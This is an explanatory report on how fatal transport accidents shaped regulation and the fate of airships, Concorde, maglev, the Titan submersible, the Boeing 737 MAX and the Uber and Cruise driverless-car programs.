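Germany carried on with passenger airships. The *Hindenburg* began flying between Germany and the Americas in 1936. On 6 May 1937 it caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, killing 35 of the 97 people aboard and a man on the ground. American and German investigators thought the most likely cause was static electricity igniting leaking hydrogen. The ship had not skipped any approval, and there is little evidence that haste caused the fire, although the ship was about half a day late and had a full return flight waiting, with many passengers going to the coronation of George VI.

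The airline withdrew its other passenger airship, the *Graf Zeppelin*, within days. Germany planned to continue with helium, which doesn't burn, but nearly all the world's supply came from the United States. In 1938, after Germany had annexed Austria, the American interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to allow any exports. The next airship, *Graf Zeppelin II*, flew on hydrogen and never carried a paying passenger.

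The fire ended hydrogen passenger flights, but it probably brought the end of passenger airships forward by only about two years. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat in June 1939, and war broke out in Europe that September. Helium would not have made large airships safe. The US Navy's *Akron* used it and crashed into the sea in 1933, killing 73 people, twice as many as the *Hindenburg* fire.

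### Rooftop helicopters, Concorde and the Transrapid

New York Airways flew passengers by helicopter between Manhattan and the city's airports, for some of its years from the roof of the Pan Am Building, 59 floors above the street. On 16 May 1977 the landing gear of a parked helicopter collapsed with the rotor still turning. The blades killed four people on the roof, and a piece of one fell and killed a woman on the street. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the collapse to metal fatigue, which had also destroyed Comet airliners.

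The rooftop never reopened, but the airline kept flying from other sites until another helicopter crashed at Newark in April 1979, killing three people. The airline went bankrupt within weeks. Its business had been weak since 1965, when Congress ended the federal subsidy for helicopter airlines. Flights from the roof had stopped in 1968 because they lost money, and had resumed only three months before the 1977 accident. Without the subsidy, the airline would probably have failed even if that accident hadn't happened.

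Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, had a long test program and flew passengers for 24 years without a death. On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another airliner. A tire burst, and a piece of it hit the wing hard enough to rupture a fuel tank. The fuel caught fire and the plane crashed, killing all 109 people aboard and four on the ground.

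French investigators found that Concorde tires had burst or lost pressure 57 times before the crash, and that debris had pierced fuel tanks in six of those incidents. Regulators and the airlines had responded by improving the tires and wheels but had kept the aircraft flying, much as NASA kept flying the shuttle after foam had come off on earlier flights.

British and French regulators withdrew Concorde's certificate in August 2000. Engineers lined the fuel tanks with Kevlar, protected some of the wiring and fitted stronger tires, and passenger flights resumed on 7 November 2001, 470 days after the crash. By then the September 11 attacks had reduced demand for business travel. Maintenance was becoming more expensive, and in April 2003 both airlines announced Concorde's retirement. The last passenger flight was that October.

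Concorde had failed in the market long before the crash. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy it in 1973, and only 14 entered airline service, all with the British and French state airlines. British Airways later made an operating profit on it, but only because taxpayers had covered most of the development cost. The crash probably ended service a few years early for an aging fleet that nobody was planning to replace.

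The Transrapid was a German maglev, a train that uses magnets to hover above its track. On 22 September 2006, one hit a maintenance vehicle at about 170 kilometers per hour on a test track at Lathen, killing 23 people. The automatic controls did not cover the maintenance vehicle, and dispatchers had cleared the train to leave while the vehicle was still on the track.

Of these accidents, the maglev collision is the least likely to have ended its kind of transport. Germany had already canceled a maglev line between Hamburg and Berlin in 2000 because of its cost. A year after the collision, the federal and Bavarian governments still agreed to fund a line to Munich's airport. They canceled it in March 2008, when the estimated cost rose from €1.85 billion to more than €3 billion. A Transrapid line in Shanghai, open since 2004, kept running.

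### The Titan submersible

*Titan* took customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 meters down. Some of its expeditions cost $250,000 a person, according to Alabama Public Radio (2025). On 18 June 2023 it imploded during a descent, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, chief executive of its maker, OceanGate.

Most deep submersibles have a spherical cabin of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. *Titan* had a carbon-fiber cylinder with titanium domes at the ends, which made it lighter and gave it room for five people. OceanGate first planned to have it approved by a classification society, a private organization that checks a vessel's plans, witnesses important tests and inspects it regularly in service. According to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), Rush was under heavy pressure for funding and decided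 that this would take too long. OceanGate gave up on classification in 2018. That year dozens of people in the industry signed a letter warning Rush of a possible catastrophe.

Rush wrote that explaining every innovation to outsiders before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation" (quoted in the Taipei Times, 2023). OceanGate also argued, correctly, that annual inspections can't ensure that a crew dives safely. But *Titan*'s hull failed, and checking hulls is a large part of classification societies' work.

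OceanGate had plenty of warning. People inside the first full-size hull heard cracking during dives in 2019, and an employee then found a crack. The engineering director refused to approve that summer's trip to the *Titanic* and lost his job soon afterward. OceanGate eventually scrapped the hull.

OceanGate tested two one-third-scale models of the replacement hull. One imploded at the pressure found at a depth of 2,800 meters, and the company stopped the other test at 2,500 meters because that model was about to fail. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fiber and switched to building the cylinder from five layers glued together. It built the full-size hull without first testing a model made this way.

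OceanGate's finished hull passed a pressure test to 4,200 meters, only 9 percent deeper than the planned dives, but the company never tested how many dives it could survive. Engineers had known since the Comet, more than 60 years earlier, that repeated pressurization could destroy a cabin.

In July 2022, as *Titan* surfaced from its 80th dive, people aboard heard a loud bang, and readings from sensors measuring how the hull stretched and compressed jumped. OceanGate plotted these readings against time, which made it hard to compare dives. When NTSB investigators plotted them against depth, they saw that the hull had behaved differently on the next three dives. The hull's layers had probably begun to separate. OceanGate then stored *Titan* outdoors through a freezing winter and towed it about 2,900 nautical miles the following season, either of which may have made the damage worse.

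Skipping classification saved less time than Rush had hoped. OceanGate canceled its 2019 expedition and postponed the one planned for 2020, so customers did not reach the *Titanic* until three years after the company abandoned classification. No one knows how long a classification society would have taken to review a carbon-fiber hull, or whether it would ever have approved one. But the nine other known submersibles that could dive below 4,000 meters were all classed or met a military standard, although none carried paying passengers.

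The Coast Guard says *Titan* also needed a government inspection because it carried passengers for hire. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and never registered the vessel in any country. But a deep-diving company had few good options under the rules. Coast Guard guidance from 1993 recommended limiting dives to the depth that rescuers could reach, which meant 45 meters for ordinary divers.

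Rush and Thomson both died in machines they had hurried into use. Their willingness to ride in them was a poor substitute for an independent safety check.

OceanGate suspended all operations after the implosion, according to *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025), but the rules have changed much more slowly. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced 17 recommendations. *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul* (Schuler, 2025) lists several, including mandatory classification, inspection as passenger vessels, and a dive and emergency plan filed before every operation. The board put most of the blame on Rush and OceanGate, and would have referred Rush for possible prosecution if he had lived. Its recommendations are not binding, and in July 2026 the Coast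 Guard's *Titan Submersible Marine Board of Investigation* page still listed no decision on them by the commandant.

Canada, where *Titan*'s expeditions set out, has done slightly more. Its transport department published requirements for passenger submersibles in April 2026, almost three years after the implosion, but they are not enforceable, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, released that June. The department had had an internal policy on passenger submersibles since 2005 but never applied it to *Titan*, partly because few officials knew about it. International guidelines from 2001 remain voluntary unless a country adopts them.

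The Titan accident ended OceanGate's business, but submersibles are still used. There were 161 in use in 2023, and the yachting magazine Dockwalk ran the headline *Failures Led to Titan Implosion but Safe Sub Journeys Remain Norm*.

### Why cars and airliners survived far more deaths

| Accident | Deaths | Fleet at the time | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| R101, 1930 | 48 | 2 British airships | steamships and airplanes |
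| *Hindenburg*, 1937 | 36 | 2 passenger airships | ocean liners, then flying boats |
| New York helicopter, 1977 | 5 | a few helicopters | taxis and trains |
| Concorde, 2000 | 113 | 13 aircraft | ordinary jets |
| Transrapid, 2006 | 23 | 1 test train in Germany | fast conventional trains |
| *Titan*, 2023 | 5 | 1 submersible | classified submersibles and underwater robots |

These six accidents killed 230 people. Car crashes killed about 38,000 Americans in 1937, which is about 230 every two days or just over. Nobody seriously proposed giving up cars. Millions of people owned and depended on them, and most fatal crashes killed only one or two people and could be blamed on a driver.

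A small fleet also makes one accident look worse in the statistics. Concorde had made roughly 80,000 flights by July 2000, so a single crash raised its rate from zero to 12.5 fatal crashes per million flights, far above the rate for ordinary jets. That figure is very uncertain. If Concorde's true rate had been one crash per million flights, the chance of at least one crash in 80,000 flights would still have been about 8 percent. The earlier tank punctures were better evidence of danger than the crash rate. Small fleets are also expensive to fix, because the cost of a redesign is split among only a few machines.

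Whether a vehicle returns to service after an accident probably depends more on whether it has a close substitute than on the size of its fleet. Only three shuttles were left after Challenger, but there was no substitute for launching astronauts, and the shuttle flew again. Concorde's passengers could take an ordinary jet across the Atlantic and arrive a few hours later.

An operator with thin profits has no money to cover a long stand-down. New York Airways could not survive a second accident, and the British government gave up R100 to save a fairly small sum. A service that loses money can survive if a government is determined to pay for it, but that support can disappear when budgets tighten, as it did in Britain in 1931.

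Wealthy or famous passengers draw attention to an accident, and there are too few of them to lobby much for keeping the service. This seems to be the weakest of the conditions, though. The German maglev ended because of its cost, and the victims of its accident were mostly ordinary visitors and workers. The prestige of human spaceflight helped keep the shuttle flying.

Early American airlines had several of the same weaknesses. They lost money without government mail contracts, carried mainly well-off passengers and competed with trains. By a commonly quoted count, they had 51 fatal crashes in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. But many companies built and flew airplanes, so no single crash stopped them all, just as Boeing kept developing jets after the Comet was grounded. Airplanes were also improving quickly, which gave investors and governments a reason to tolerate losses.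 By the time the *Hindenburg* burned, it was much harder to believe that airships were improving quickly too.

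## The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The same software had pushed one into the sea and the other into the ground. The FAA had approved the MAX through its normal process, but Boeing had kept important facts about the software from the agency, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees.

### Competing with Airbus

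In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with new engines that burned about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. The following July, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets, and in August Boeing's board approved the quicker option of putting new engines on the 737.

The 737 had been flying since 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). It therefore needed only an amended type certificate, under which much of the unchanged design keeps its old approval. Boeing applied in January 2012, and the FAA granted the certificate on 8 March 2017. Five years is no faster than usual for an amended certificate, but some decisions were rushed, especially those that might have led to more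 pilot training.

Airlines already had thousands of pilots who flew older 737s. Boeing promised that these pilots could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, with no simulator training. It agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if simulator training proved necessary, which would have come to $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150.

### The software and its single sensor

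The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At steep angles, the engine housings produced lift, which made the nose rise more easily. Certification rules require that the force needed to pull back on the controls increase steadily as an aircraft approaches a stall, the point at which the wings lose much of their lift. To comply, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

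MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, the software pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. A pilot could counter this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again five seconds later.

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. During test flights in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also needed help at low speed, and it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Several FAA specialists never learned of the change.

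Boeing judged a false activation of MCAS manageable because it expected pilots to respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Business Jet Traveler reported that House investigators later faulted Boeing's assumptions about response times, the design of MCAS, and production pressures.

Boeing also worried that regulators would require more training if they saw MCAS as a new function. Its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, believing the software would act only in rare conditions. According to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026), prosecutors later charged Boeing with misleading the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted this in a 2021 settlement, although a jury acquitted the pilot.

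Boeing passed over a known safeguard, whereas de Havilland had no such obvious fix for the Comet. Engineers had compared readings from redundant sensors for decades, and the 737 MAX already had a second sensor.

### Approval work by Boeing's employees

Boeing's in-house certification unit, part of an FAA program called Organization Designation Authorization, had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50. Each certification plan covered one part of the MAX's approval. Early in the program, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and it had also delegated the work on MCAS.

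The unit's members represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, presents the findings of an 18-month investigation. The committee's press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

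Delegation probably mattered less than the missing information. FAA engineers who believed MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees might well have approved it themselves. But keeping the work inside Boeing made it easier for the FAA to go on believing the 0.6-degree figure.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. A different crew flew the same aircraft the next day. Indonesian investigators found that the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too brief to prevent the final dive. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing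 and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

Boeing and the FAA understood the software's role within days. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the existing procedure for a runaway tail motor, but the order did not mention MCAS. In December the FAA's engineers estimated that without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, about one every three years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which Boeing expected to finish around the middle of 2019.

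An average of one crash every three years made the danger over a few months look small, especially since most of the fleet had not been built yet. But the estimate assumed that pilots would almost always handle the fault, which the Lion Air crew had just failed to do. The Comet returned to service in 1954 because nobody knew what was wrong with it, but people knew about the MAX's fault, which makes the decision to keep it in service harder to defend.

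The second crash came 132 days after the first, on 10 March 2019. A sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa. The pilots switched off the tail motor, following the FAA's order, but the engines were still at takeoff power and the aircraft was going too fast for them to wind the tail back by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

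### Twenty months on the ground

China grounded the MAX the next day and Europe the day after. The FAA followed on 13 March and lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, about 46 months after the grounding. Poor trade relations with the United States may have lengthened that wait.

*Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports billions of dollars in losses for Boeing. In January 2020, the company estimated $18.6 billion, consisting of compensation to airlines and extra production costs. That is more than 120 times what the discount on Southwest's first order would have cost. In the third quarter of 2026, Boeing made about $0.7 billion in settlement payments to the Justice Department, probably under a 2025 agreement over the crashes.

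The MCAS repair accounted for only part of the 20-month grounding. By May 2019 Boeing had developed new software that compared both sensors, acted only once each time the angle rose too high, and left the pilot enough control to overcome it. In June, simulator tests exposed a separate weakness in the flight computers. Regulators then reviewed more of the aircraft, including its wiring, and the pandemic slowed the work. Regulators also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again, the requirement Boeing had tried hardest to avoid.

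### Months saved and months lost

Nobody knows how long a fuller review of MCAS before 2017 would have taken. Six months is a reasonable assumption, since Boeing needed about that long to write the new software after the Lion Air crash. A review that also covered the flight computers and wiring might have taken 12 or 18 months.

| Assumed extra review | Months lost on balance, with a 20-month grounding | Chance of a grounding above which the shortcut loses time on average |
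|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14 | 30% |
| 12 months | 8 | 60% |
| 18 months | 2 | 90% |

The last column is the extra review time divided by 20. It matters because the people who approved the MAX could not know that it would crash. But the FAA's estimate of about 15 crashes implies that at least one was practically certain over the fleet's life unless somebody found and fixed the fault first, and Boeing had little reason to look for it.

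Because of the pandemic, the shortcut set airlines back somewhat less than the length of the grounding suggests. They parked much of their fleets from March 2020, so they would hardly have missed the MAX during the last eight months of the grounding. If only the first 12 months count, a six-month review would still have saved time, and a 12-month review would have broken even. These figures leave out the deaths and Boeing's losses, either of which would justify a much longer review.

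### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve each member of a company's certification unit. It also can't delegate the safety assessment of a critical system until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS, though they still let the FAA delegate some certification work.

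Another provision barred the FAA from approving a new airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system, which sorts cockpit warnings by urgency. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the 737 MAX, didn't have one and were not going to be approved in time. Congress exempted them just before the deadline, on condition that Boeing improve the angle-of-attack system, including on aircraft already flying. Congress had therefore loosened part of the law two years after passing it, which would not happen if safety rules only ever tightened.

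### How much longer approvals took

The MAX 7 first flew on 16 March 2018 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026). Boeing planned to deliver it in 2019, but the FAA did not approve it until 3 August 2026. The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (Haynes, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*, 2026). The Canadian airline WestJet should receive the first MAX 10 in 2027 (Werner, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*, 2026).

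| Aircraft | First flight | FAA approval | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777-200 | June 1994 | April 1995 | 10 |
| 787-8 | December 2009 | August 2011 | 20 |
| 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 |
| 737 MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | about 100 |
| 737 MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 64 |
| 777-9 | January 2020 | none by early December 2026 | 82 so far |

AFP blames the new law for much of the MAX 7's delay. But AVweb's *MAX 10 Clears New FAA Testing Milestone* cites an engine de-icing problem that affected both the MAX 7 and MAX 10. The heater that keeps ice off the front of the engine could overheat the housing around it, and pieces might break off. Before approving the MAX 7, the FAA (2026) required a redesigned heater. It also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts, which it linked to the 2020 law and NTSB recommendations.

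The MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same heater and kept flying, with instructions to pilots to limit its use in dry air. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the MAX 7 could enter service on the same terms. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died, and the panel was unrelated to the heater, but senators objected to the exemption and Boeing withdrew its request within the month.

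The MAX 7's approval came 89 months after the grounding began. The grounding took up roughly the first 20 months. About 38 more passed before Boeing withdrew its exemption request, and the last 30 or so were mainly a wait for the new heater. The tougher approval process could thus account for up to about three years of that time, though the pandemic and Boeing's own mistakes fell in the same period. The heater problem was an engineering fault, but the panel accident also caused part of the wait, because without it the FAA might have granted the exemption.

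The end of the MAX 10's certification program also suggests that paperwork was not the only bottleneck. The last planned test flight, in July 2026, completed a test campaign that included the new heater, according to AirlineGeeks' *Boeing’s 737 MAX 10 Completes Final Test Flight*. At that point Boeing counted only 32 percent of the system safety assessments as complete, Airways reported. The FAA approved the aircraft about three months later.

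Engineering faults explain more of the delay to the 777X, the family that includes the 777-9. Boeing once planned the first delivery for December 2019. Engine trouble pushed the first flight from mid-2019 into 2020, before the new law existed, and a door blew off during a stress test, according to One Mile at a Time's *Boeing 777X Deliveries Delayed Again, As Certification Issues Drag On Into 2027*. A later test aircraft pitched without a command from the pilots, and the FAA questioned whether the design was mature, Vasile notes. After the MCAS crashes, regulators were unlikely to treat uncommanded pitching as a minor problem.

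In late 2025 Boeing moved the first delivery of the 777X to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge. Airways reported that the company blamed the certification process, not a new fault. But in September 2026 the engines were still awaiting approval after their seals wore out too soon, according to *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, on the German site airliners.de. Stricter certification and unfinished engines have both delayed the 777X, and either alone would have made it late.

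Other makers also had some delays, but they lost much less time than Boeing. In early 2022, Gulfstream's owner expected extra FAA software checks to delay the G700 business jet by three to six months. The FAA approved the jet in March 2024, more than a year after the revised target. Airbus delivered its long-range A321XLR in 2024, about a year late, but mainly because of a problem with fire protection around a new fuel tank.

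Airlines did not abandon the MAX. The MAX 10 alone had 1,555 orders when the FAA approved it, according to Haynes. Airlines stayed partly because Airbus had sold out its competing jets for years ahead, so an airline that canceled its MAX order, unlike Concorde's passengers, had no quick substitute.

### Delegation comes back

After the crashes, the FAA also took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. Such a certificate confirms that one finished aircraft is safe to operate and, as Airways explains, is separate from approval of the design. MCAS was a design fault, present in every correctly built MAX, so inspecting each aircraft more closely would not have found it. The measure made more sense for the 787, which had production faults, and later for the MAX, after the missing bolts were discovered.

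The FAA (2025) returned part of this authority in September 2025. Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternating weeks, and over the next eight months the FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks. The FAA (2026) then returned the authority for every new MAX and 787 from 20 July. Alternating weeks were a sensible way to loosen a rule because the FAA could compare the results before deciding. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was watching, so the results may not hold once it watches less closely.

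The FAA has also relaxed its limits on production. It capped MAX output at 38 a month after the panel accident, raised the cap to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Its inspectors remain in Boeing's factories. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years, so company employees still do approval work on new designs, within the limits of the 2020 law.

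## Driverless cars after the Uber and Cruise accidents

No federal agency approves the design of a driverless car before it goes on the road. Boeing's employees can approve parts of their own aircraft only because the FAA lets them, but American carmakers and the companies whose AI now drives passengers around American cities need no such permission.

### How the United States oversees driverless cars

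The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for new cars. Under a system called self-certification, makers test their own cars and declare that the cars meet the standards, without official approval. If a defect turns up later, NHTSA can order a recall, which for a driverless car usually means new software. In the European Union, an authority has to approve each type of car before anyone can sell it.

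No federal standard sets how well the software must drive. The existing standards are written for cars with human drivers, so a car without a steering wheel or brake pedal needs an exemption. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, has kept both in its cars, so it doesn't need an exemption. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

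States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use, and the state's utilities commission authorizes paid rides. The DMV reviews what a company submits but doesn't test the cars. Other states ask for much less, and in June 2019, 21 of them had no rules on testing, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Driverless car companies therefore didn't quite bypass certification, because there was no usual approval to skip.

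### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own sensors and software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
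|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | unknown object or vehicle, switching several times | kept going |
| 2.6 | bicycle | kept going |
| 1.5 | unknown object, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle, fully in the car's path | began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | bicycle | sounded an alarm and prepared to slow gently |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But Uber's engineers had not allowed for jaywalkers, and each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road.

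They had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning during the pause. After it, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. When the pause began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Judging by the braking that police thought possible on that road, it could have stopped in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to act, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

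Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars were likely to interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors. Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it dropped the second so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule in less than a year. Uber had removed known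 safeguards, partly to go faster, and like Boeing with MCAS, it relied on a person to correct the software within seconds.

Uber stopped testing in every city the day after the accident, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. Testing resumed after nine months, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then Uber had restored the second operator, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

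The Uber crash did little to delay other companies. Toyota and Nvidia temporarily paused their road tests, but Arizona let companies other than Uber continue under the same rules, which it had not tightened by late 2019. Pennsylvania issued new testing guidance in the summer after the crash, and state officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied.

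The accident may also have delayed a federal law. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let each manufacturer put up to 100,000 exempted cars a year on the road instead of 2,500. The bill died in the Senate in 2018, but several senators had objected to the plan before Herzberg's death.

### The injury in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had been selling driverless rides in San Francisco since June 2022. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

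Cruise (2024) gave California's utilities commission two reports on the accident, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultants Exponent. According to Exponent, a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on.

The car moved again because its software misclassified the collision. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, out to one side, so the software recorded a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the software failed to recognize this because of an error in its map. The car reached 7.7 mph and stopped for good only when one wheel turned out of step with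 the others and the software treated this as a malfunction.

Over 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met federal and state officials the next day. Cruise's executives were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact, and they gave journalists a clip that ended before the dragging. In the meetings with officials, staff played or tried to play the full 45-second video, but poor internet connections interrupted it several times, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day but left the dragging out of its written report.

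On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, but still allowed it to test with a safety driver. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave as its main grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but no proof that anyone meant to mislead them. That finding deserves limited weight because the firm did not interview the regulators and, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out, its clients included both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) also noted that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The settlement included a $500,000 fine and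 gave prosecutors three years in which to revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

### How the two businesses ended

Uber sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora. The unit was losing large sums and the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business, so the Tempe accident was probably one of several reasons for the sale. Aurora used some of the unit's engineering work and began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. Uber now offers Waymo's cars through its app in some cities.

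The link is closer for Cruise. It stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. By January 2024 it had lost its leaders and about a quarter of its staff, Fortune (2024) reported. In December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition. Both problems were real, but Cruise had spent 14 months without driverless service while Waymo grew to more than 150,000 paid rides a week. GM might have given up anyway, but the accident and its aftermath probably brought the decision forward.

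### Waymo's growth

San Francisco's city attorney wanted the state to act against the whole industry. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), issued the day of the suspension, repeated a request that the utilities commission reverse its approval of unlimited expansion for driverless cars. The commission instead let Waymo expand to Los Angeles in March 2024.

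By September 2026 Waymo served 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, its most there so far, though its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In October it had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in little more than two months (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have started smaller services.

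In published comparisons, Waymo has a better safety record than human drivers. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, studied its first 56.7 million driverless miles in a 2025 paper. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human drivers in the same places, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similar drop in injury claims over 25 million miles.

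Waymo has an interest in these results, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason alone. The results are weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers average only about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million miles.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars after some drove past stopped school buses. The next month one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB is investigating, and NHTSA opened its own evaluation on 28 January 2026. Neither case led to a general halt like the one at Cruise.

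### Why one firm paid most of the price

California issues permits to each company separately, so the DMV could suspend Cruise's without affecting Waymo's. This suits the technology fairly well, because all of a company's cars can share a software fault that a rival's cars don't have. Regulators followed the same logic when they grounded the 737 MAX but let Airbus jets keep flying. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the NRC applied many of its new requirements to every American reactor.

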